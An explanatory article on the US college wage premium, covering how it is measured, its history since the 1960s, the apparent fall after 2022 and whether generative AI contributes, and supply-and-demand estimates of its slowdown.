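# The declining earnings premium of a college degree, and whether AI is speeding the decline

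## What the college premium measures

The college wage premium is the gap in pay between workers with a college degree and workers without one. In the United States, the usual comparison is between people with a bachelor's degree and people whose schooling ended with high school. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) finds from federal survey data that most of the growth in that gap since 1961 came between about 1980 and 2000. Since then, the gap has mostly been flat. One wage series shows a sharper drop after 2022, the year generative AI reached the general public, and economists disagree about whether the technology is part of the cause. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because people use "the premium" to mean different quantities.

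### Ratios, percentages and log points

If a college graduate earns $1,500 a week and a high-school graduate earns $1,000, the premium is 1.5 as a ratio and 50% as a percentage. Economists mostly use the difference between the natural logarithms of the two wages, which here is about 0.405, or 40.5 "log points" after multiplying by 100. Logs are convenient because a regression on log wages gives the gap directly and because changes from year to year can be added together. A log gap of d (0.405 here) equals a percentage premium of 100 × (e^d − 1).

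Converting a log gap to a percentage changes the number little when the gap is small (a log gap of 0.05 is 5.1%), but a good deal when the gap is as large as the college premium. José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that the US premium fell from a log gap of 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract, which is reprinted in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Graduates therefore earned about 87% more than the comparison group in 2022 (e^0.626 is 1.87) and about 78% more in 2026 (e^0.575 is 1.78). This fall can be expressed as 5.1 log points, about 9 percentage points, or a 5% drop in graduates' pay relative to the comparison group's.

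### The comparison group and the measure of pay

The size of the premium depends on which groups are compared. In 2025, high-school graduates aged 25 and over who worked full time earned a median of $966 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*. People with only a bachelor's degree earned $1,578, or 63% more. Including people with master's, professional or doctoral degrees, who make up nearly two-fifths of graduates working full time, raises the graduate median to $1,740, or 80% more than the high-school median.

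Widening the comparison group to everyone without a bachelor's degree adds people who never finished high school, whose median earnings of $770 raise the premium, and people with two-year associate degrees, whose median of $1,135 lowers it. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) compares everyone who has at least a bachelor's degree with everyone else and reports a premium of about 90%. It uses averages where the Bureau uses medians, and averages give more weight to very high earners, most of whom are graduates.

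Statistical adjustment also changes the measured premium, though by less. Bengali and colleagues compare full-time workers aged 25 to 64 whose highest credential is exactly a bachelor's degree with those who have exactly a high-school diploma. Adjusting for age and race lowers the gap in their 2023 data from 75% to 71%. The Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality publishes an hourly version that also adjusts for gender and region.

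| Source | Graduates | Comparison group | Pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Bachelor's only | High school only | Median weekly | 63% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Bachelor's or higher | High school only | Median weekly | 80% |
| Bengali and colleagues, 2023 | Bachelor's only | High school only | Average weekly | 75% raw, 71% adjusted |
| Cleveland Fed, 2022 | Bachelor's or higher | Everyone else | Average weekly | About 90% |

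The premium is larger in weekly pay than in hourly pay because graduates work longer hours. Deming (2023), in *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?*, found that employed graduates average more than 40 hours a week between the ages of 34 and 56, while the average for less educated workers peaks at around 38. If a graduate earns $30 an hour for 42 hours a week and a high-school graduate earns $20 an hour for 38, the hourly premium is 50% and the weekly premium is 66%. An annual premium also includes any difference in weeks worked.

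Nearly all these numbers come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The CPS records pay in two ways. Interviewers ask about current weekly or hourly pay in the fourth and eighth of a household's eight interviews, which gives the monthly earnings records, and an annual supplement collects earnings for the previous calendar year. The two records can differ on whether the premium is rising or falling, as well as on its size. Bengali and colleagues, using the supplement, found that the gap widened slightly after the pandemic. They note that other economists, using hourly pay from the monthly records, found faster wage growth among the less educated.

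A change in how the Census Bureau masks very high pay in its monthly records, which it does to protect privacy, can also distort estimates of the premium since 2022. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, explain that until March 2023 the Bureau recorded any weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount. The following month it began phasing in a rule that records such workers' pay as the average for the top 3% of earners. The new rule raised recorded pay at the top regardless of any change in actual pay. Because graduates are overrepresented among top earners, researchers who don't adjust for the change will tend to overstate the premium after 2022, which would hide a decline.

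### The premium and the effect of a degree

People who finish college differ from people who don't in ways that employers would pay for anyway, so a 63% premium does not mean that college raises a given person's pay by 63%. In the long-running youth survey that Deming uses, graduates outscored people with a high-school diploma or less by about 1.3 standard deviations on a military aptitude test. Adjusting for test scores lowers the college premium by about a fifth, but the scores capture only some of the differences between the two groups.

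Economists try to estimate the causal effect of education by comparing people whose schooling differed for reasons unrelated to their ability. Some compare identical twins with different amounts of education. Others use reforms that raised the school-leaving age, so that one year's pupils had to stay longer than the previous year's. *Causal Returns to Education* (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2025) compares such estimates with ordinary regressions on the same data. A 1994 American twin study estimated that one more year of education raised earnings by 9.8%, against 7.4% from an ordinary regression. A 2006 study of leaving-age laws in the US, Britain and Canada gave 14.2% against 7.8%. A German study of a similar reform found no gain. Across 182 estimates, the causal figure averages 9.7% a year and the ordinary one 7.0%. A later version of the paper, with 191 estimates, also gives an average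 of about 10%.

Removing the advantage of ability unexpectedly raises the estimate. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos offer two main reasons. Survey respondents misreport their schooling, which lowers ordinary estimates, and reforms change the schooling of people who would otherwise have left early, for whom an extra year may be worth more than average. *The Returns to Education* (Clark and Nielsen, 2026) offers another explanation. It gathers 79 estimates from leaving-age and child-labour laws, averaging 8.2%, and finds that the least precise estimates tended to be the largest, as one would expect if researchers or journals dropped imprecise results close to zero. There were also fewer negative estimates than chance would produce. After correcting for the missing studies, Clark and Nielsen put the true return at between 0 and 3%. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos had already objected to an earlier version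 of this argument because large negative returns to schooling are implausible, so fewer such estimates should exist in the first place.

That debate is mostly about teenagers whom the law kept in school for another year, so it bears only indirectly on college. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares applicants to the 35 public universities in Texas whose test scores fell just above or just below an admission cutoff, and who were otherwise alike. The typical student who just got in gained one additional year of four-year college, became 12 percentage points more likely ever to earn a bachelor's degree, and eventually earned 8% more. A gain of 8% for each year of college compounds to about 36% over four years, roughly half the raw earnings gap between college and high-school graduates. This estimate is rough because finishing a degree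 may be worth more than four separate years, and students at the cutoff are not typical of all students. It still suggests that college has a large causal effect on earnings, though one well below the headline premium.

Differences in who goes to college are less of a problem for measuring the decline in the premium than for measuring its size. Write the measured log earnings gap in year t as R(t) + B(t), where R is the causal effect of the degree and B is the part due to who goes to college. The change in the gap between two years is the change in R plus the change in B, so if B stays constant, it cancels out, however large it is. Levy Yeyati and colleagues make this argument for their own estimates and note that it depends on the mix of workers not shifting over the period.

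It is fair to assume that B, the part of the premium due to differences in ability, stays constant over four years. The assumption is much weaker over forty years, because the people who now stop at high school are a different part of the population from those who stopped there in the 1960s. B can also change when the people do not, because it depends on what employers pay for ability as well as on how ability is distributed. A technology that made raw aptitude less valuable would therefore shrink the measured premium even if colleges taught as much as before.

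### Costs and jobs

The premium also differs from the return on the money a student spends, which weighs higher pay against tuition and the wages given up while studying. That return can fall even when the premium doesn't change. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that a four-year degree cost 40% more in 2022–23 than in 2000–01, while the premium barely changed. Even so, the College Board calculates in *A College Degree Still Pays Off* (2026) that the typical graduate has recouped the cost by their mid-30s.

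A rate of return is easy to confuse with a gain in earnings. Mountjoy's students at the cutoff had an internal rate of return of 26%, equivalent to a savings account with 26% interest, but their earnings rose by only 8%. The rate is so high because grants covered the additional tuition, so the modest gain in pay cost the students very little.

College graduates also have an advantage in finding and keeping work. In 2025, according to the College Board, unemployment among 25-to-34-year-olds was 3.1% for college graduates and 5.8% for people without a degree. The wage premium doesn't include this advantage because it is calculated only from people who earn a wage, and often only from those who work full-time. A slump in hiring of young graduates could therefore leave the premium unchanged, or even raise it if the graduates who failed to find work would have earned the least.

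### The premium over a career

Graduates start with a modest earnings lead that grows for decades. Deming found an hourly premium of 27% at age 25 and 60% at age 55, using a survey that followed Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979 for almost forty years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Baby boomers with more education had higher growth rates in real earnings* reports that inflation-adjusted pay for graduates of the same generation grew by 5.3% a year between the ages of 25 and 34, compared with 2.3% for people who stopped at high school.

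Deming traces at least half of the widening to the kind of work college graduates do. On his account, a degree provides, in part, access to jobs in which people keep learning. The share of college graduates in professional jobs rises from 28% in the year before graduation to 50% two years after it, while the jobs of high-school graduates change little in the first years after school. Professional work tends to be less routine, and pay in less routine work keeps rising. In occupations at the less routine end of his scale, real wages are more than 20% higher after 15 years in the same job. In the most repetitive occupations, wage growth nearly stops after four years.

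New graduates' pay is therefore a poor guide to what a degree is worth over a lifetime. A low starting salary may be followed by decades of faster growth. Conversely, if jobs with steep pay growth became harder to enter, most of the loss would show up in the premium only years later. The 60% premium at age 55 comes from people who left college around 1980. Deming finds that the premium rose with age for every group born between 1941 and 1990, but there is no data yet on today's graduates at 55.

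### Technology, exposure and difference-in-differences

The standard explanation for the rise of the premium is skill-biased technological change, in which new technology raises the productivity of educated workers more than that of others. Computers took over routine clerical and manual tasks, which people without degrees mostly did, and made analytical work more productive. This bias may not last. In the model of *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, skilled workers are better at learning to use a new technology, but their advantage fades as the technology becomes standardized and others can use it too.

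Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, could have the opposite effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from tacit knowledge, the judgment that comes with practice. Schools mostly teach the first kind, and a language model supplies it cheaply. Most studies date the technology's arrival to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This precise date is convenient, but use at work spread gradually and the models have since become far more capable. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) disputes the date for a different reason, placing the start of the deterioration in exposed jobs earlier.

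Researchers estimate which workers AI might affect by giving each occupation an exposure score. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It links each of ten AI applications, such as language modelling and image generation, to 52 human abilities in O*NET, a US government database of what jobs require, then weights the abilities by how common and important they are in each occupation. Accountants score 1.48, software developers 1.23 and construction labourers −1.62. A rival index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rates tasks by whether a language model could substantially cut the time they take at the same quality. A high score on the Felten index does not show whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive.

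Exposure to AI also overlaps heavily with education. Before ChatGPT's release, 71% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations had a college degree, compared with 9% in the least exposed quarter. Comparing the two groups' wages would therefore mostly measure the college premium.

Difference-in-differences avoids this problem by comparing changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues apply it to the return to schooling, the percentage rise in wages that goes with one more year of education. In the most exposed occupations, that return fell from 7.5 log points before ChatGPT to 6.9 after it. In the least exposed, it was 1.7 in both periods. Subtracting one change from the other gives (6.9 − 7.5) − (1.7 − 1.7) = −0.6, or −0.55 before rounding. This subtraction removes the permanent difference between the two groups and anything that affected both equally.

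The remainder is an effect of AI only if the two returns would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so before November 2022, and they can repeat the calculation with a false date. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use January 2020 and get −0.02. These checks cannot rule out another shock that hit exposed occupations at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. The method also cannot detect any effect that the two groups share. If AI had lowered the return to schooling by the same amount in every occupation, the estimate would be zero.

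## The wage record from the 1960s to 2026

*The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* describes the path of the US college premium between 1940 and 2020 as W-shaped, with two falls and two recoveries. Of these falls, the annual CPS supplement covers only the second, in the 1970s, because its earnings data begin in the early 1960s.

In the series that Bengali and colleagues built from the supplement, college graduates earned 47% more than high-school graduates in 1961. By 1980, after years of rapid growth in the number of graduates, the gap had fallen to 39%, McKay reports. It then doubled, reaching 79% in 2000. Since then it has moved between about 67% and 80%. It slipped after the recession of 2007–2009, rose slightly after the pandemic and stood at 75% in 2023.

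The Cleveland Fed's estimates are higher throughout: about 60% in the late 1960s, more than 100% around 2000 and about 90% in 2022. Both sets of estimates use the annual supplement and the weekly pay of full-time workers, so much of the difference must come from the Cleveland Fed's broader groups. It compares everyone with at least a bachelor's degree to all other workers.

*Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* (Valletta, 2018) reports average hourly pay by level of education. In 2015, high-school graduates averaged $17.98, people with only a bachelor's degree $30.93 (a premium of 72%), and people with advanced degrees $39.48. Weighting each group by its share of employment gives a premium of about 79% for all college graduates over all non-graduates, so the Cleveland Fed's broader grouping adds about 7 percentage points in these data. The grouping doesn't explain the fall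 after 2000, though. The same calculation for 2000, a year near the Cleveland Fed's peak, gives 74%, so the broad premium in Valletta's hourly data rose between 2000 and 2015.

### The plateau in other data

Valletta also estimated the premium separately from the two CPS sources, the monthly earnings records and the annual supplement, adjusting for age, race, sex, marital status and region. The results, in log points relative to high-school graduates, are close to each other for 35 years. (The supplement's last column refers to pay in 2014.)

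| Group and source | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's only, monthly records | 27.0 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 47.5 | 47.7 |
| Bachelor's only, annual supplement | 26.0 | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Advanced degree, monthly records | 38.3 | 55.3 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Advanced degree, annual supplement | 36.8 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 |

Most of the rise in the premium for people with only a bachelor's degree came in the 1980s. Growth slowed by more than half in the 1990s and had nearly stopped by the 2000s. The lead of people with advanced degrees over those with only a bachelor's degree grew by 4 to 5 log points in each of the three decades after 1980, reached almost 25 in 2010, and then slipped a little. Valletta checked whether a few fields that employ many graduates explained the flattening. Leaving out teachers and librarians raised the premium by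 2 to 4 log points but did not change its trend, and leaving out finance, insurance and real estate made almost no difference.

Ashworth and Ransom (2019), in *Has the college wage premium continued to rise?*, grouped workers by year of birth instead of calendar year and compared results from five national surveys. For each birth year, they measured the wage gap between full-time workers aged 25 to 34 with exactly a bachelor's degree and those with exactly a high-school diploma. The gap rose steeply for people born between 1950 and about 1965, then flattened for those born from around 1970, who began turning 25 in the mid-1990s. The evidence for the flattening comes from four of the surveys, because the fifth, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, had too few people born after 1963 to be useful.

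One of those four, the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, shows an outright decline. These surveys follow the same people for many years, and in them the premium fell for people born between 1980 and 1984. The difference from the CPS is larger than sampling error would explain. Ashworth and Ransom suspect the survey's design but could not identify the cause. They argue that people who drop out of such surveys tend to be low earners, so losing them should raise the measured premium rather than lower it. The 2007–2009 recession hit these birth years hard, but it should have affected all the surveys alike.

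They also raise a problem with every bachelor's-only series. If more of the most able graduates go on to graduate school, those left in the bachelor's-only group will be weaker on average, and the premium will fall even if employers value a degree as much as before. Valletta's figures allow a rough check, because this sorting cannot affect a premium that counts all graduates, including those with graduate degrees. In the monthly records, that broader premium rose by 4.8 log points between 2000 and 2010, twice as much as the bachelor's-only one, and then stayed flat until 2015. Sorting may explain some of the slowdown in the 2000s, but it can't explain why growth stopped after 2010.

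### Whose pay changed

The premium rose for different reasons among men and women. Between 1979 and 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012), inflation-adjusted median weekly pay fell by 19.1% for men with only a high-school diploma and rose by 16.3% for men with a college degree. The gap between them widened by 36 log points, 21 of which came from the fall in high-school graduates' pay. Among women, pay rose by 3.6% for high-school graduates and 30.8% for college graduates, so the gap widened because college graduates' pay rose faster.

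Graduates' earnings had also stopped rising by 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women's earnings growth higher than men's at all education levels, 1979-2000* puts the rise since 1979 at 16.7% for male graduates and 30.4% for female graduates, almost exactly the same as the increases from 1979 to 2011. Bengali and colleagues find that graduates' average real earnings began to drift down around 2000 and recovered only after the 2007–2009 recession. After 2000, pay grew slightly faster for women with high-school diplomas than for women with degrees.

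Estimates of real pay vary with the price index. In Valletta's averages, which combine men and women and use a slower-rising index, high-school pay grew by 10% between 1980 and 2015. The choice of index does not affect the premium, because it scales college and high-school pay by the same factor.

Among people who worked full time all year, median earnings in 2004 were $49,050 for high-school graduates and $85,810 for those with at least a bachelor's degree, in 2024 dollars (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025). By 2024, high-school graduates' pay had risen by 3.2% and degree holders' pay by 6.3%, which raised the premium from 75% to 80%. APLU's *New U.S. Census Bureau Research Shows Growing College Earnings Premium* (2025) publicized this result on behalf of public universities.

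### The fall since 2022

The strongest evidence of a recent fall comes from Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín, who found in the monthly earnings records that the log premium dropped from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. In their abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution, they describe a "sustained contraction" after four decades of expansion. The four decades of expansion are harder to accept than the contraction, because Valletta, using the same monthly records, found that growth had slowed sharply by the 2000s and stopped after 2010.

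Their study shares only the change from 2022 to 2023 with the Bengali series, which ends in 2023. This may explain why they found a fall while Bengali and colleagues found a slight rise after the pandemic in the annual supplement. Official medians suggest that most of the fall came after 2023. Each quarter the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates median weekly pay for full-time workers aged 25 and over from the same monthly interviews. The table compares only first quarters because the figures are not seasonally adjusted, and it counts anyone with at least a bachelor's degree as a graduate.

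| First quarter | High-school graduates | College graduates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $792 | $1,426 | 80% |
| 2022 | $827 | $1,525 | 84% |
| 2023 | $884 | $1,621 | 83% |
| 2024 | $901 | $1,680 | 86% |
| 2025 | $953 | $1,754 | 84% |
| 2026 | $977 | $1,763 | 80% |

The first three rows come from Generations College's *Earning Outcomes Data (2020-2025)* (2026), a copy of the official table. The next two come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the last from its April release (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Third-quarter gaps were similar, at 80% in 2022, 79% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. The Bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, high-school graduates earned $993 a week and college graduates $1,752, a gap of 76%.

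Averaged over the first three quarters of each year, the gap fell from 83% in 2022 to 78% in 2026. That is about 2.6 log points, half the fall that Azar and colleagues report. The two estimates can differ because a median doesn't reflect changes in earnings at the very top. The same average was 81% in 2021, so 2022 was an unusually good year for graduates by this measure, and starting there makes the fall look larger.

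The fall in the premium came mostly from a rise in high-school graduates' pay. Between the first three quarters of 2022 and the same period of 2026, median pay rose by 17% for high-school graduates and 14% for college graduates. Consumer prices also rose by about 14%, so college graduates' median pay kept pace with inflation, while high-school graduates' rose by between 2% and 3% in real terms. Damage to college graduates' jobs would not by itself explain that gain, though their pay might have outpaced inflation without such damage.

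These medians are too noisy to draw conclusions from one or two quarters. The gap jumped from 75% in the last quarter of 2024 to 84% in the first quarter of 2025. Yearly figures can also be misleading. From 2024 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay for all workers with only a bachelor's degree rose by 2.3%, even though the medians for men and for women in that group each rose by 3.6%. The Bureau says such anomalies can occur when the mix of workers shifts or when many people report the same round number. The 2025 figures also omit October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

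The two CPS sources nearly agree for 2024, the only recent year for which official medians from both are available here. The annual supplement gives a gap of 80% and the monthly records give 82%. The remaining conflict concerns the years from the pandemic to 2023. Bengali and colleagues suggest that their method may explain it. They divide a year's earnings by weeks worked, while the economists who found faster growth among the less educated used hourly pay and different statistical adjustments. Bengali and colleagues also count only full-time workers, which could matter because pay rose fastest in low-paid jobs. The supplement cannot show whether the premium fell between 2025 and 2026, because interviewers will not ask about 2026 earnings until 2027.

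### How the survey records very high pay

Estimates based on average pay in the monthly records also depend on how researchers handle top-coding, the masking of very high pay. The Census Bureau changed its top-coding rules in 2023. The old cap of $2,884.61 a week, or about $150,000 a year, had been fixed since 1998, so it affected more people every year as wages rose. By early 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2023 Current Population Survey User Note*, it was masking 4 to 5% of values, more than the 3% required by the Bureau's privacy rule.

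The new rule applies only to the top 3% of earners each month and records each of them at the group's average pay. People who earn more than the old cap but fall outside the top 3% now appear at their actual pay, apart from some rounding. The Bureau introduced the rule for households that joined the survey from January 2023. The first of them answered earnings questions in April 2023, when the new values began to appear. Households that had joined earlier kept the old cap until they left the survey, the last of them in March 2024. Because the change entered the data over a year, its effect can look like a trend.

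The old cap mostly hid the earnings of college graduates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a quarter of full-time workers with at least a bachelor's degree earned more than $2,586 a week in 2025, and a tenth earned more than $3,848. The old cap lies between those two amounts. Nine-tenths of high-school graduates earned less than $1,910, which is below the cap.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that one in six college graduates and one in fifty high-school graduates earn more than the old cap, and that the new rule raises their recorded pay by 40%, or 33.6 log points, on average. Average recorded pay then rises by 5.6 log points among all college graduates and by 0.7 among all high-school graduates. The measured premium goes up by about 5 log points, though actual pay has not changed. That would be enough to hide a true fall of the size Azar and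 colleagues report.

Applying the old cap in every year, and treating it as actual pay, creates an error in the other direction. If everyone's pay rose by 14%, as graduates' median pay did between 2022 and 2026, people already above the cap would show no increase. With the same shares as before, the measured premium would fall by about 2 log points even though the true premium had not changed. A reported fall based on averages may therefore be too small or too large, depending on which correction is used.

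Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoid both errors by assuming only that a worker with a masked value earned at least the threshold, and estimating the rest from the shape of the wage distribution. When they treated the new values as actual earnings, their estimate of the fall in the return to schooling in AI-exposed occupations shrank from 0.55 log points to 0.09, partly because the new rule assigns the same pay to every masked worker in a given month, whatever their education. When they applied the old cap to all years but still treated it as a minimum, the estimate was 0.53. They point to top-coding as one difference between their work and a 2026 working paper by E. Absawy, which used CPS data and found a rising education premium.

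The problem has little effect on medians, because raising the recorded pay of someone already in the top half does not change the median. A reply in *Are increasing wages measured by EARNWEEK2 the result of top-code changes?*, a thread on the user forum of the data distributor IPUMS, makes this point and advises researchers working with averages to run their analysis with and without the masked workers. The official medians show a smaller recent fall, but they are useful evidence that the fall is more than a recording error.

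### Whether the decline is long-running

Most of the long series on the college premium are flat or nearly flat after 2000, and the Census Bureau's medians rose. The Cleveland Fed's series shows a long-running decline, from more than 100% around 2000 to about 90% in 2022, and the National Longitudinal Surveys may show one for the youngest workers. Converting the changes to log points makes their speeds comparable.

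| Series | Period | Change in log points | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali and colleagues | 1961–1980 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Bengali and colleagues | 1980–2000 | +25.3 | +1.3 |
| Bengali and colleagues | 2000–2023 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Cleveland Fed | About 2000–2022 | −5 or more | −0.2 or more |
| U.S. Census Bureau medians | 2004–2024 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics medians | 2022–2026, first three quarters | −2.6 | −0.6 |
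| Azar and colleagues | 2022–2026 | −5.1 | −1.3 |

The evidence better fits a plateau from about 2000, followed by a fall that began sometime between 2022 and 2024. The speed of the fall is much less certain. If Azar and colleagues are right, the premium has been shrinking about as fast as it grew in the 1980s and 1990s, and it fell as much in four years as it did in more than twenty in the Cleveland Fed's series. If the medians are a better guide, the premium has been shrinking about half as fast, and part of the fall only reverses a rise between 2021 and 2022.

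## Supply-and-demand accounting of the slowdown

The share of American workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from less than 15% in the 1960s to over 40% in 2022, according to the Cleveland Fed. A larger supply of graduates would usually lower their relative pay, yet it was higher at the end of that period than at the start. Economists infer that employers' demand for graduates grew even faster than supply, and call this a race between education and technology. By the same reasoning, relative pay plateaued after 2000 because either supply grew faster or demand grew more slowly. Most of the evidence suggests that demand slowed. But economists can't observe demand directly, and their estimates of the slowdown depend heavily on how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers.

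### The standard equation

Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, start from a formula for the economy's total output, Q. It has two inputs, hours of skilled labour (S, roughly the college-educated) and hours of unskilled labour (U, the rest):

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are the hourly productivity of each kind of labour, and α is the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers. The exponent ρ determines how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. Economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

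One more hour of skilled labour adds Q^(1−ρ) × αa^ρ × S^(ρ−1) to output. One more hour of unskilled labour adds Q^(1−ρ) × (1 − α)b^ρ × U^(ρ−1). If employers pay each group what its last hour adds, the ratio of the two wages is the first expression divided by the second. Total output cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(wage ratio) = d − (1/σ) × ln(S/U), where d = ln[α/(1 − α)] + ρ × ln(a/b).

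The term d is relative demand. Skill-biased technological change raises it, either by making skilled workers relatively more productive or by giving them a larger share of the work. Autor and colleagues multiply d by σ to express it as a quantity, D. If D grew by 3 log points a year and the wage ratio didn't change, employers would take on about 3% more graduates per non-graduate each year. The premium rises when D grows faster than relative supply and falls when it grows more slowly.

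### Why the elasticity matters

In an example from the Cleveland Fed, graduates go from one-third of the workforce to two-thirds, so their supply relative to other workers rises fourfold, from 0.5 to 2. If demand doesn't change, the wage ratio is multiplied by 4^(−1/σ), so it falls by 24% if σ is 5 and by 60% if σ is 1.5. These percentages apply to the ratio of wages, not to the premium. If graduates start with a premium of 60%, a ratio of 1.6, they would end up earning 21% more than other workers in the first case and about a third less in the second.

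Neither happened, so demand must have grown, and the lower σ is, the more it must have grown. In the Cleveland Fed's data, relative supply rose about fivefold between the late 1960s and recent years, from 0.2 to about 1, while the wage ratio went from 1.6 to 1.9. If the whole shift in demand came from graduates' relative efficiency, a/b, the equation can be rearranged to show how much efficiency had to grow:

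growth in a/b = (growth in wage ratio)^(σ/(σ−1)) × (growth in relative supply)^(1/(σ−1))

These rounded figures give a 1.9-fold rise if σ is 5, which makes the exponent on supply 1/4, and a 42-fold rise if σ is 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. The Cleveland Fed's calculations, which start in 1963, give a doubling with the higher σ and a 48-fold rise with the lower one.

The Cleveland Fed considers the larger number implausible. It implies that if two non-graduates could have replaced one graduate in the 1960s, it would now take 96. Output should then have grown to about six times its actual level, unless non-graduates lost about 85% of their efficiency. With σ at 5, the implied loss is only about a third. The Cleveland Fed takes this higher value of σ from research by Mark Bils, Barış Kaymak and Kai-Jie Wu, who studied schooling and wages around the world and found that returns to education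 held fairly steady as attainment rose.

This is a good argument against a low σ only if efficiency explains all of the growth in demand. Demand can also grow through a rise in α, the share of work that goes to graduates. With σ at 1.5, a rise in α from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase demand as much as the 42-fold rise in efficiency.

Assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 5, the Cleveland Fed finds that graduates' relative efficiency stopped growing around 2000. The number of graduates kept growing, so their relative pay began to fall. It projects a further fall by 2042 if both trends continue.

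### Estimating the slowdown

Bengali and colleagues estimate the elasticity and the demand trend from the same data instead of taking the elasticity from elsewhere. They use earnings for 1961 to 2023 and divide workers aged 25 to 64 into 16 groups, eight five-year age bands for each sex. The grouping extends a method that David Card and Thomas Lemieux published in 2001 and applied mainly to men. It accounts for 30-year-old graduates being imperfect replacements for 60-year-old ones. Each group's premium then depends on the relative supply of graduates in the whole economy and on how far the group's own relative supply differs from that.

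The groups are close substitutes. If the supply of graduates in one group grows 10% relative to the others, that group's premium falls by only about 1%. Employers can therefore switch fairly freely between male and female graduates, so the growth in women's education matters for everyone's pay. Women with college-level skills overtook women with high-school-level skills in total hours worked around 2010, and by 2023 their total was almost 50% higher. Among men, the two skill groups reached equal hours only near the end of the period.

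Bengali and colleagues first fit the equation with a straight-line demand trend to the years before and after 1996. The last row of the table shows the trend multiplied by the elasticity, which converts it into a quantity.

| | 1961–1996 | 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the premium of 10 log points more relative supply | −4.0 log points | −1.7 log points |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.5 | 6.0 |
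| Demand trend in wage terms, per year | 2.0 log points | 0.5 log points |
| Demand trend in quantity terms, per year | 5 log points | 3 log points |

The early estimates fit the early years well but predict later years poorly. Extended to 2023, they overpredict the premium by about 25 log points. They imply that college graduates would earn roughly 120% more than high-school graduates, but the actual adjusted gap was 71%.

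Measured in wages, the yearly demand trend fell by three-quarters, from 0.020 in the early period to 0.005 in the later one. The slowdown was smaller when measured in hiring. At a constant wage ratio, the number of graduates employers wanted per non-graduate still grew by 3% a year, down from 5%. The rest of the drop in the wage measure comes from the higher elasticity, because a given shift in demand moves wages less when workers are easier to replace. Bengali and colleagues count this change as part of demand too. But the later elasticity is very imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval running from about 3 to more than 30.

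The preferred model is fitted to all the years together and lets both the demand trend and the elasticity change gradually. In this model, demand raised the premium at a steady pace until the mid-1980s, raised it more slowly after that, and lowered it from about 2010. Supply lowered the premium until about 2005, most strongly before the 1980s.

After 2005 the estimated effect of supply turns positive, as though additional graduates raised graduates' relative pay. Bengali and colleagues are cautious about this result. When they re-estimate the effect over a moving window of years, it stays negative, so they conclude only that supply now holds the premium down less than it used to. The same caution should apply to the demand estimate, because the two contributions together have to account for the change in the premium. If the estimated supply effect is too high, the estimated demand effect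 is probably too low. A simpler version, with a curved demand trend and a fixed elasticity, shows demand growth slowing but never reversing. The slowdown in demand growth is therefore better supported than the reversal in 2010.

Online job advertisements offer a check that does not depend on the equation. Bengali and colleagues find that advertisements for college graduates have declined since 2010 relative to those for high-school graduates. The business cycle may explain some of this decline. Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* points out that employers often raise educational requirements when unemployment is high and may drop them when workers are scarce. Unemployment was very high in 2010, so employers were probably asking for degrees more often than usual at the start of the series.

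### The case for supply

Autor and colleagues put more weight on supply, at least in explaining the premium's rise. They estimate that a 10% increase in college-educated labour, relative to other labour, lowers graduates' relative pay by about 6%, which implies a σ of 1.62. Their *Online Appendix to Extending the Race between Education and Technology* uses that value to divide a century of changes in the premium between supply and demand. All figures are in log points per year.

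| Period | Relative demand | Relative supply | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 1.66 | 2.57 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 1.80 | 2.63 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 4.21 | 2.28 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 0.20 |

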